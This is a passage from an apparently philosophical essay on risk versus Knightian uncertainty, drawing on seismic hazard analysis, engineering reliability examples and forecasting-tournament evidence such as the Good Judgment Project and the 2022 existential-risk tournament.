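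Binmore accepts Bayesian methods where similar priors have worked well in similar cases, but he rejects the claim that they are the only rational way to decide everything. Spiegelhalter is a subjectivist, but he makes a similar concession in Stats + Stories' *The Art of Uncertainty*, where he calls it "nonsense" to suppose that in real life people can list all the options and outcomes and give them probabilities.

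A subjectivist can reply that the trader doesn't need to describe the whole world to price her copper ticket, only a question that someone will eventually be able to answer. This is true, so people can have credences about matters far too complicated for Savage's full theory. But a subjectivist who replies this way gives up part of what the theorem offered, because the trader's price may conflict with her other beliefs in ways she hasn't noticed, and she may change it on further thought without learning anything new about copper.

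Binmore's objection succeeds against the claim that Savage's theory applies everywhere, but it doesn't restore Knight's difference in kind. Ellsberg's urn is about as small as a world can be, since anyone can list its possible contents, and yet nobody supplies the odds for black. An insurer, on the other hand, can measure the odds of a kitchen fire without listing everything that might happen in a kitchen. And chess involves no dice and no hidden information, but Savage still thought it too big. (Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, which fits chess only if one ignores the labour of working through the positions.)

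Whether a world is small therefore depends on what a person can list and work through, so a faster computer or more time can make a problem manageable without changing the world. This limit on analysis differs from the thin evidence about the bent coin, because more evidence would not have helped the detective, who already had the fact she needed. A person who has left a relevant possibility off the list is in a harder position, since the theorem gives probabilities only to the possibilities listed.

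## The view that the categories describe problems

Whether a problem counts as a small world depends partly on the time and computing power available. Engineers, economists and philosophers have made similar observations about other categories of uncertainty. These observations suggest a third view, that the categories describe problems. A problem here is a question together with the data, models, computing power and time that someone has for answering it. People face risk when those resources are good enough to find the odds, and Knightian uncertainty when they are not. The difference is how tractable the question is with those resources.

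### The argument in steps

The argument compares cases in which the world stays the same and something else changes:

1. If a category describes only the world, it can't change while the relevant part of the world stays the same.
2. Categories do sometimes change in this way, when a person gets new information, adopts a different model or asks a different question.
3. Those categories therefore don't describe only the world.
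4. One person whose information stays the same can find one question about a thing easy and another hopeless, so the categories don't describe only the person either.
5. They describe the combination of a question and the means of answering it.

A sealed litre of air illustrates the fourth step. At room temperature and normal pressure it holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each colliding with others billions of times a second. Someone who knows only the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas cannot trace one molecule, and can give only even odds on which half of the container it will occupy a minute from now. The same person can calculate the pressure with a formula from a school textbook, because the pressure depends on all the molecules together and their irregularities almost cancel out. For example, the number in the left half typically differs from half the total by about six parts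 in a trillion.

A subjectivist can accept this example and say that the observer has a credence of one half about the molecule and credences concentrated near a single value for the pressure. That is true, and a full set of credences would also show how much another measurement would help, as it did with the bent coin. But it would not show what further calculation might reveal, which was the detective's difficulty with the pantry key.

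No single work seems to make the whole argument that all the categories describe problems. Lo and Mueller supply the best-known cases in which information changes the category, but they also keep a level for uncertainty that no information can remove. The cases about models come mostly from people who estimate earthquake and structural risks, and they were discussing aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, not Knight's distinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, supply the idea of a scale of tractability, but for a different purpose.

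### Coins, eclipses and the price of fish

Lo and Mueller describe a coin-tossing machine used by the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery. A spring flips the coin into a cup. After careful adjustment, a coin that starts heads up lands heads up every time. Lo and Mueller conclude that a coin toss can occupy any of their five levels of uncertainty "just by varying the information available to the observer".

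The machine replaces an unsteady hand with a uniform spring, which changes the world as well as the information, so it isn't a clean test of this. Filming an ordinary toss with a high-speed camera and calculating the result before the coin lands would be a better test. Spiegelhalter's covered coin is cleaner still, since the coin has already landed and only he has looked. Lo and Mueller also don't explain how a coin toss could ever have been at level 5, their level for ignorance that hard thinking can't remove.

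Eclipses make a better case because nobody can interfere with them. In one rare type of total solar eclipse, one edge of the track of the Moon's shadow misses the Earth. Only 49 of these occur in the 10,000 years from 4000 BCE to 6000 CE. Suppose that someone with a century of records and no astronomy treats them as random events with the same chance p every year. The true frequency is 0.0049, and the standard error of an estimate from T = 100 years is

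√(p(1 − p)/T) = √(0.0049 × 0.9951/100) ≈ 0.007

The typical error is larger than the number this person is trying to estimate. If the eclipses were random, there would be a 61% chance of finding none in a given century. Their rarity is an obstacle only for someone who has to rely on counting them, since an astronomer who knows the orbits can predict every one very accurately.

Lo and Mueller place solar eclipses at level 5 for people 3,000 years ago and at level 1 today. This seems to conflict with their definition of level 5 as ignorance that hard thinking can't remove, because hard thinking did remove it. Either eclipses were never at level 5, or the level means ignorance that nobody can remove with the methods available at the time. Lo and Mueller accept the second reading when they write that a phenomenon can change level as technology and understanding improve. On that reading, even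 their deepest level describes what people can do about a question.

Their third case comes from economics. Suppose that the demand for fish and the supply of it follow

Q = d₀ + d₁P + d₂Y + random shock (demand)

Q = s₀ + s₁P + s₂C + random shock (supply)

where Q is the quantity, P the price, Y the income of households and C the cost of production. An economist wants to know d₁, how strongly buyers respond to the price, but has only a record of past prices and quantities. One week fishmongers sell 100 kilograms at $10, and the next week 90 kilograms at $12. Perhaps bad weather reduced the catch and buyers responded to the higher price by buying 5 kilograms less for each extra dollar. Or perhaps buyers also happened to want more fish that week, in which case they are more sensitive to price than the figures suggest. Each observation is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve,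 and both curves may have moved since the last one. Lo and Mueller point out that an infinite record of such points would not separate them.

Data on income and costs would let the economist estimate the supply and demand curves separately, which no amount of the original data would allow. If fuel for the boats becomes more expensive, supply changes but people's appetite for fish does not. Comparing weeks with different fuel costs and the same incomes therefore shows how buyers respond to price, once there are enough weeks for the random shocks to average out. Changes in income reveal the supply curve in the same way. Lo and Mueller describe this as a move from level 5 to level 4.

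The difficulty also depends on the question. If incomes, costs and tastes go on varying as they have in the past, a long record of sales is a good basis for forecasting next month's sales. Lo and Mueller's claim that forecasts of the quantity demanded would be hopelessly unreliable without the extra data therefore seems too strong. But the record alone is no use for predicting the effect of a change it doesn't contain, such as a new tax on fish, because the economist needs the separate curves for that.

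### One fault, two models

Engineers who design a dam or a nuclear plant need to know how likely strong earthquake shaking is at the site. In the 1990s a group of American specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, advised analysts estimating this likelihood to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty strictly separate. In 1997 a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the advice in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* and asked whether the distinction was clear enough to rely on so heavily.

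The panel gave the example of a site in the eastern United States, where geologists know little about the faults. One analyst might model earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region. Another might model individual faults, while unsure how many there are, where they run and how much stress they are under. Because the second analyst knows so little about the faults, both would arrive at about the same mean hazard (the chance of strong shaking, averaged over all the uncertainties), but the second would report far more epistemic uncertainty.

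Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the first analyst thinks that destructive shaking occurs at random with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year. The second thinks there is one chance in ten that a fault runs close to the site. With the fault, the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and without it there is no danger. The second analyst's mean is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.001

which is the first analyst's figure.

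| Yearly chance of destructive shaking | Evenly spread earthquakes | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Both analyses are of the same site. A regulator who used the median would see a hazard in the first analysis and none in the second, while one who used the 95th percentile would think the site ten times as dangerous in the second as in the first. Analysts often preferred the median, but the panel warned that decisions based on it depend on an essentially arbitrary choice between legitimate models.

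The committee had already conceded that the division was "somewhat arbitrary", and had cited de Finetti among those who believe that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The panel concluded that the labels are ambiguous unless one accepts this belief. The panel's conclusion therefore supports subjectivists as much as it supports people who think the labels describe problems.

The panel did not think the mean was enough, however, when estimates may change after the building is finished. Suppose the regulator requires stronger foundations wherever the mean yearly chance exceeds 1 in 500, and that these cost $2 million during construction or $30 million afterwards. At present the mean is only 1 in 1,000, so the owner may build without them. If geologists are going to survey the site next year, there is one chance in ten that they will find the fault and the owner will have to pay $30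 million. That is an expected cost of $3 million, so it is cheaper to strengthen the foundations now. If nobody is ever going to survey the site, the ground is the same but the owner can save the $2 million, at least as far as the regulator is concerned. In the panel's account, the decision should take into account how much epistemic uncertainty new knowledge might remove during the life of the project, but not the total amount.

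Liou and Abrahamson (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the labels in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, which considers models that predict how hard the ground will shake in a given earthquake. They attribute aleatory variability mainly to physical effects that a model leaves out, and epistemic uncertainty to doubt about whether the model handles the included effects correctly. A simple model therefore has more aleatory and less epistemic uncertainty than a complex one. They keep the distinction, but divide the uncertainty into six terms so that analysts count every part of it exactly once. It is easy to count an effect twice by adding it to a model and forgetting to shrink the random term that used to cover it.

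Machine-learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", have much the same argument about their programs' predictions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) collects definitions that contradict one another. Suppose a program has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. By one definition its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, and by another it is close to zero, because only two hypotheses remain. The essay also reports a test of twelve methods for scoring the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.8 and 0.999, so they seem to measure much the same thing. That is a serious problem for the scores, but the distinction can be sound even if nobody has found a good way to measure it. *Rethinking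 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to a two-way scheme too simple for the field. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model of analysis. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction but accepts that researchers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by reformulating the problem, for instance by measuring more features of each case.

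### Why the labels can still matter

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept that the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" depend on the modeller, but advise keeping them. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. According to ICLR Blogposts, they regard the choice as subjective and think an uncertainty can change from aleatory to epistemic when someone finds a new way to investigate it.

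One reason to keep labels defined like this is that people can use them to see where research might help. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a similar reason. If a decision is difficult because of epistemic uncertainty, it may be worth gathering more intelligence first, if there is time and the cost is reasonable. If the difficulty comes from erratic sensor readings, switching to a more reliable technology may be the better remedy.

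Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider a second reason more important. Uncertainty about a quantity that several components share can make their failures dependent, and an engineer who overlooks this will get the wrong answer. Suppose that a plant has two backup pumps from the same production batch. Either the batch is good and each pump has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed, or it is bad and each has a 0.19 chance. The engineer thinks the two equally likely. For either pump alone, the chance of failure is

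½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.19 = 0.10

An engineer who treats the failures as independent will multiply 0.10 by 0.10 and conclude that both pumps will fail with probability 0.01. But the pumps are good together or bad together, so the correct figure is

½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² = 0.0181

In general, the probability that both pumps fail is the square of the average failure probability, plus the variance of the failure probability. Here that is 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181, nearly twice the result of the first calculation. If the first pump fails, the engineer should become 95% confident that the batch is bad and raise the estimate of the other pump's chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.181.

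Extra pumps from the same batch therefore provide less protection than they seem to. With three pumps, the chance that all of them fail is 0.00343, compared with 0.001 if the failures were independent. With ten, the chance is about 300 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

This is a good reason to ask what the pumps have in common, but it isn't quite a reason to ask whether the uncertainty is epistemic. If each pump came from a different batch, and the quality of one batch revealed nothing about another, the engineer would be just as ignorant about each pump, and the chance of losing two would really be 0.01. A lightning strike that disables both pumps would make their failures dependent even if lightning were pure chance.

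Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition is also in some tension with their main reason for using it. If nobody can test the batch, the doubt about its quality is aleatory by their definition, yet the pumps still share that doubt, and the chance of losing both is still 0.0181. A subjectivist who tracks how news about one pump would change her credence about the other will get the right answer without either label. In practice, engineers may find it easier to remember a label than to work through all those credences.

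### One weld in eight versions

Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) tested whether relabelling makes any difference to a real safety study in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*. They did the work for the US Department of Energy, as part of a programme on extending the lives of nuclear plants. Some engineers had suggested that ambiguity about the labels was harmless as long as it didn't affect the conclusions.

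They modelled a weld in a pipe that connects to a reactor's pressurizer. Cracks can form and grow in such welds, lowering the pressure at which they burst. The model calculates this rupture pressure after 60 years of operation from about a dozen inputs, such as the stress left in the metal by welding. All the main inputs were classed as aleatory in one version, all as epistemic in another, and some as each in five more. Each input had the same probabilities in all seven versions, which differed only in the labels. In an eighth, some of the probabilities were also different.

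The computer kept the two kinds separate by running one loop inside another. The outer loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs. For each set, the inner loop drew 3,000 sets for the aleatory inputs, which gave nine million rupture pressures in each version.

When Unwin and colleagues pooled all nine million results, the labels made no visible difference. In the first seven versions, for instance, the share of runs in which a crack started within 60 years stayed between 96.17% and 96.26%. They then analysed the results as someone who takes the labels seriously might. For each set of epistemic values, they averaged the rupture pressure over the inner loop, then calculated the level that this average would exceed with 95% probability. That level varied by more than 30 megapascals between versions, about twice the pipe's operating pressure. It depended heavily on how they had labelled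 the stress left by welding.

A simpler example shows where such a difference comes from. Suppose a weld is equally likely to burst at 20 or 100 megapascals. If the uncertainty is aleatory, the inner loop mixes the two values and the average is always 60. If it is epistemic, the outer loop fixes the value first, so the average is 20 half the time and 100 the other half. An analyst who wants to be 95% sure that the average is at least the reported value will report 60 in the first case and 20 in the second. Yet the chance that the weld will burst below 50 megapascals is one half in both cases.

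Unwin and colleagues concluded that if analysts want to keep the distinction in studies like this, their conclusions are unlikely to survive a change of labels, and they will need more consistent and defensible grounds for assigning those labels. The model was a simplified demonstration of one component, so it can't show how often relabelling matters, but it does show that relabelling can matter.

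Those grounds might lie in the question the study is meant to answer. Someone who wants to know whether one particular weld will burst needs the pooled results, which the labels don't change. Someone responsible for a hundred welds may also want to know how likely many of them are to burst at about the same pressure. That depends on which unknown quantities the welds share, as it did with the pumps. The physics of a single weld doesn't determine whether the stress left by welding is shared. It might be shared if one contractor made all the welds in the same way, and mostly separate if each was made by hand under different conditions.

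### A continuum of tractability

Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote about tractability because they had to decide which dangers to include in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book they edited. Researchers can count craters and track objects that are not going to hit the Earth, and this evidence constrains the probability of an asteroid impact quite tightly. No comparable evidence exists for a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon within ten years, or for a global totalitarian regime before the end of the century. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that estimates of such risks have to rely largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement.

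They still refused to limit the book to dangers that scientists can study rigorously, because this would have excluded many of the largest. It would also have created a false dichotomy between "scientific" and "speculative" risks, where there is really "a continuum of analytic tractability". They were therefore justifying chapters on speculative dangers, not claiming that Knight's distinction, or the one between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, comes down to tractability. They also noted that it can be reasonable to choose a research topic partly because it looks solvable, and not only because it is important.

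Bostrom and Cirkovic also make a point that fits the argument about information. If no sizeable asteroid is on course to hit the Earth in some long period, there is in one sense no objective risk during it. But until astronomers have mapped all the dangerous orbits, people have to reckon with a subjective risk. Similarly, it can be sensible to stay out of an empty cave if one doesn't know whether there is a lion inside. In both cases, looking can remove the subjective risk without changing the asteroids or the cave. They call the distinction between objective and subjective risk "often hard to make out", but they don't abandon it, and their asteroid example depends on there being a fact about where the asteroids are going.

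Their continuum also works better for individual questions about a danger than for the danger as a whole. Craters can help us estimate how often large asteroids strike, but they provide very little evidence about how a modern society would cope afterwards. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that in many catastrophes much of the damage comes from the effects on social order. The frequency of asteroid impacts is therefore near one end of their scale, while the death toll from an impact is much nearer the other.

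### Chance, chaos and an open future

The word "only" matters in the third step of the argument because a category that changes while the world stays fixed may still depend partly on the world. Whether someone can climb a mountain depends on the mountain as well as on the climber and the equipment. We can also keep the person, the instruments and the question the same and change the object. A student with a ruler and a stopwatch can predict the position of an ordinary pendulum many swings ahead. If the student hangs a second pendulum from the first and gives both a hard push, the same measurements soon become useless for prediction. The argument therefore shows that the categories describe more than the world, but not how much the world contributes.

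Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, holds that the two kinds of uncertainty come from different sources and have "fundamentally different meanings". Li compares our position to looking at a random reality through imperfect glasses. For example, as engineers collect more data on the wind on a building, they can better estimate its long-term pattern, but the wind itself remains random.

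This accurately describes a building designer's situation. More records will improve the designer's estimate of how often severe gusts occur, but nothing will reveal the exact gusts forty years from now. A crane operator who wants to know this afternoon's wind, however, can look at a forecast, and for that question much of the supposedly random part becomes predictable. Li's distinction is clear once the question and the available data are fixed, as one would expect if the categories describe problems.

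Quantum mechanics is a harder case for this view. On the standard interpretation, nothing in the present state of a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, so no further information about the atom would improve a prediction of the decay time. If that is right, aleatory uncertainty about the atom describes the world. Unwin and colleagues make this exception, writing that outside the quantum domain, irreducibility is a matter of practicality more than principle. Lo and Mueller are less careful, and describe probabilistic mechanisms in general as stand-ins for deterministic processes too complex to model in any other way.

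Quantum chance does not support the idea that some events lack probabilities. Physicists know the odds of radioactive decay as well as almost any odds, so in Knight's terms it is a case of risk. Even when chance is part of the world, how predictable the answer is also depends on the question. Nobody can say whether one atom will decay within its half-life, the time in which it has an even chance of doing so. But among 10²⁰ such atoms, the number that decay in that time will typically be within about one part in ten billion of half.

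Chaos raises a different difficulty. A chaotic system may follow exact laws with no chance in them, but small errors in measuring its starting point grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles at a steady rate, a forecast remains useful for roughly

doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error/initial error)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because the error would grow back to its old size in about ten doublings. The doubling time is a fact about the atmosphere, and it limits what any realistic improvement in measurement can achieve. If tiny quantum events can grow similarly, even perfect measurements would leave weather far in the future uncertain.

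People can still answer other questions about a chaotic system. Bostrom and Cirkovic note in a footnote that if a long record shows impacts occurring once every thousand years on average, with no trend or cycle, it is reasonable to assign a probability of about 0.1% to an impact next year. This is true whether the underlying process is chaotic, truly random or something else. A person can therefore have well-founded odds without knowing whether the uncertainty is ultimately aleatory, although odds based on more specific information, such as the orbit of an approaching asteroid, would replace them.

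Shackle and Davidson would not find these cases decisive, because most of them concern facts that are already settled or laws that do not change. The orbits that produce eclipses existed long before anyone understood them, and the fault either runs under the building or does not. If the price of copper in twenty years depends on choices nobody has made yet, then by their account an economist has nothing comparable to discover. No one has moved that price from level 5 to level 1, and the history of astronomy does not guarantee that anyone will.

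The view that the categories describe problems is compatible with an open future. The question about copper is intractable with present means, and an open future may be the reason. It matters a great deal whether it is. If economists merely lack the right data, as they did with the fish market, it makes sense to look for them. If the answer does not exist yet, more research can at best reveal what people are likely to choose, which may still be worth knowing, since people's choices can be free and also fairly predictable.

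## Whether events called unquantifiable can be forecast

Forecasters have put numbers on wars, elections and epidemics, so researchers can check how predictable people's choices are. Keynes thought that nobody could calculate the probability of a European war. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes him alongside the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought probabilities were "of no real value" unless they came from plenty of reliable data. If they were right, numerical forecasts of such events should be no better than guesses. Keynes could allow a little more, since he thought people can rank some probabilities without numbers, but numbers should still convey nothing beyond a few rough words such as "likely" and "unlikely".

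### How to score a forecast

One outcome says little about a forecast of 70%, so researchers average the errors of many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some papers add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score. All the scores below are on the scale from 0 to 1.)

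Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. Someone whose credence is p and who reports f should expect to score

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara forecast the same twenty events. Eight of the first ten happen, and two of the last ten.

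| | First ten events | Second ten events | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clara | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, since half the events happened, but he can't tell anyone which to prepare for. Anna beats him by 0.09 because she separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, a skill researchers call resolution. Clara separated them equally well but was overconfident, which made her score 0.01 worse.

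Measuring calibration means grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave and counting how often the events in each group happened, so it doesn't require a set of similar wars. Knight noticed this possibility when he suggested asking how often a person's judgement has been right.

### The Good Judgment Project

In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, held forecasting tournaments to find out whether anyone could do better. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won.

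The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, most of them American men, and asked them questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and their 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 participants. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants could update their forecasts until a question closed.

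After the first year, the project put sixty of its best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five teams and called them superforecasters. The table shows second-year scores on questions that were open for at least a month.

| Average Brier score | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Teams trained in probability | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
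| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In a question's first week, untrained individuals were only slightly more accurate than someone who always said 50%, though the comparison is rough because a few questions had more than two possible answers. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters' scores didn't fall back towards the average in either of two successive years, as they should have if the previous year's scores had just been luck. The superforecasters also had better teammates, and made nearly eight forecasts per question when other people made one or two, so their scores don't measure talent alone. But teamwork and effort wouldn't help anyone forecast the tosses of a fair coin, so the scores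 still suggest that the events were at least partly predictable.

Mellers and colleagues found calibration "remarkably good" overall, though forecasters were somewhat overconfident. When forecasters said they were 100% certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

The project did better still by combining forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that its best combinations were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of daily forecasts. This is less impressive if the answer was usually "no". If only a fifth of the events had happened, for instance, someone who always said "no" would have been right 80% of the time. Stronger evidence is that these combinations were 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone on the same questions.

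One of the project's worst failures came on a question about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate at which such events had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, even worse than untrained individuals. Yet 20% may have been a sensible forecast, since events with that probability should happen one time in five. Forecasters could reach it from past frequency without imagining this particular killing.

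### What rounding costs

These results count against the claim that numerical forecasts are no better than guesses, but forecasters might have done as well by choosing from a few words instead of giving numbers. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 participants in the project made on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories, rounded each forecast to the middle of its category, and scored it again. With three categories, for instance, every forecast above two-thirds became 83.3%.

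The numbers of categories were chosen to match the language of intelligence reports. Writers use phrases such as "we judge" to indicate only that they think something is more likely than not, which makes two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and a scale from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven.

| | Original Brier score | Average increase with seven categories | With three | With two |
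|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because many of their scores were close to zero. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to three categories changes the forecast to 16.7% and the score from 0.0004 to 0.028, which is about seventy times as high but still good. On the median question, superforecasters lost 10% with seven categories, 55% with three and 142% with two.

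So numbers convey more than two or three words can, but most people gained very little from precision beyond seven categories. For untrained individuals, a loss of 0.5% is less than 0.001 on the Brier scale. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability.

Defenders of credence ranges can accept these results. Seven equal categories are each about 14 percentage points wide, so most forecasters would have lost little accuracy by reporting a range that wide and letting readers take the middle. The results are harder to reconcile with the claim that evidence about world politics supports only very wide ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.7.

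The study didn't ask anyone to forecast in words, so it didn't directly compare words with numbers. But it probably favoured words, because it assumed every reader would understand them the same way. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good.

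### Forecasts for 25 years

People in the rounding study made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas Keynes was writing about the price of copper in twenty years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Thirteen people made these forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions secede.

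The table compares these people with a formula that gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. The formula had an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that share beforehand.

| Brier score | Formula | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
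| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. This is possibly because building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists understand, while there is no comparable knowledge for predicting secessions.

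This evidence is encouraging but thin. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' success on that subject depends heavily on having picked out those three. The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat forecasts about the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, although a single nuclear test can settle several of them.

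Rare catastrophes are even harder to learn from. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse.

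### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat continuing the trend.

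Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably get all four wrong, so these were not four independent mistakes.

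Forecasters made the opposite mistake with green technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and experts' was $3.50. The tournament's most striking errors were about new inventions, one of Keynes's examples of real uncertainty.

Continuing a trend is also a way of forecasting, so the success of the simple methods is not evidence for Keynes. The result suggests that these forecasters' judgement added little to the trend, not that there was nothing to predict.

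The institute also found almost no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. Good short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so their record doesn't yet help anyone choose between long-term estimates.

### Questions that a judge can settle

The most serious objection to drawing conclusions from tournaments is that they select questions that are already fairly tractable, so good scores may reveal little about how well other questions can be forecast. A judge must be able to tell what the answer was, and in most tournaments the answer must arrive within months. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* points out that most published forecasts fail the first condition because they are too vague about both the event and the forecaster's certainty. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making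 organisation, found old long-range forecasts hard to assess for the same reason, and added that the data needed to check a precise forecast may no longer exist.

Forecasters can reply that IARPA chose its questions to reflect the concerns of people who make foreign policy, not to suit statistical models. The questions covered epidemics, military clashes and changes of leader. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use the project's results to argue against the view that unique events have no probabilities. *Risk and uncertainty* uses Tetlock's work in the same way. Friedman and colleagues add that the value of precise numbers depended very little on a question's region or topic and persisted across the time spans in their data.

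This is a good reply to the claim that wars or epidemics as such are beyond quantification, but it doesn't apply to every question about them. People can give useful odds on whether two countries will fight before the end of the year, but that is no evidence that they could do so for the next forty years. It also doesn't help with questions such as how a war would change a society, because no judge could mark the answers right or wrong. The same war can therefore raise some questions that people can forecast and others that they can't, as one would expect if the categories of uncertainty describe problems.

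Kay and King could accept the tournament results and still deny that the results matter much. Tetlock and colleagues cite their worry that such research falsely reassures people that the unknowable is knowable. Kay and King recommend asking "What is going on here?", but a judge couldn't score an answer to that question. Forecasters might break it into smaller questions that can be scored, but they would first have to decide which ones matter, and scoring well on them wouldn't show that they had chosen well.

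This argument applies less to one of Kay and King's own examples, whether bin Laden was in the compound, because the raid soon revealed the answer. The project's questions were all about the future, so they provide no direct evidence on questions about the present. Friedman and colleagues expect questions about the present to be easier, since the forecaster doesn't also have to allow for what might change, but they had no data to test this.

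### Results that would move each side

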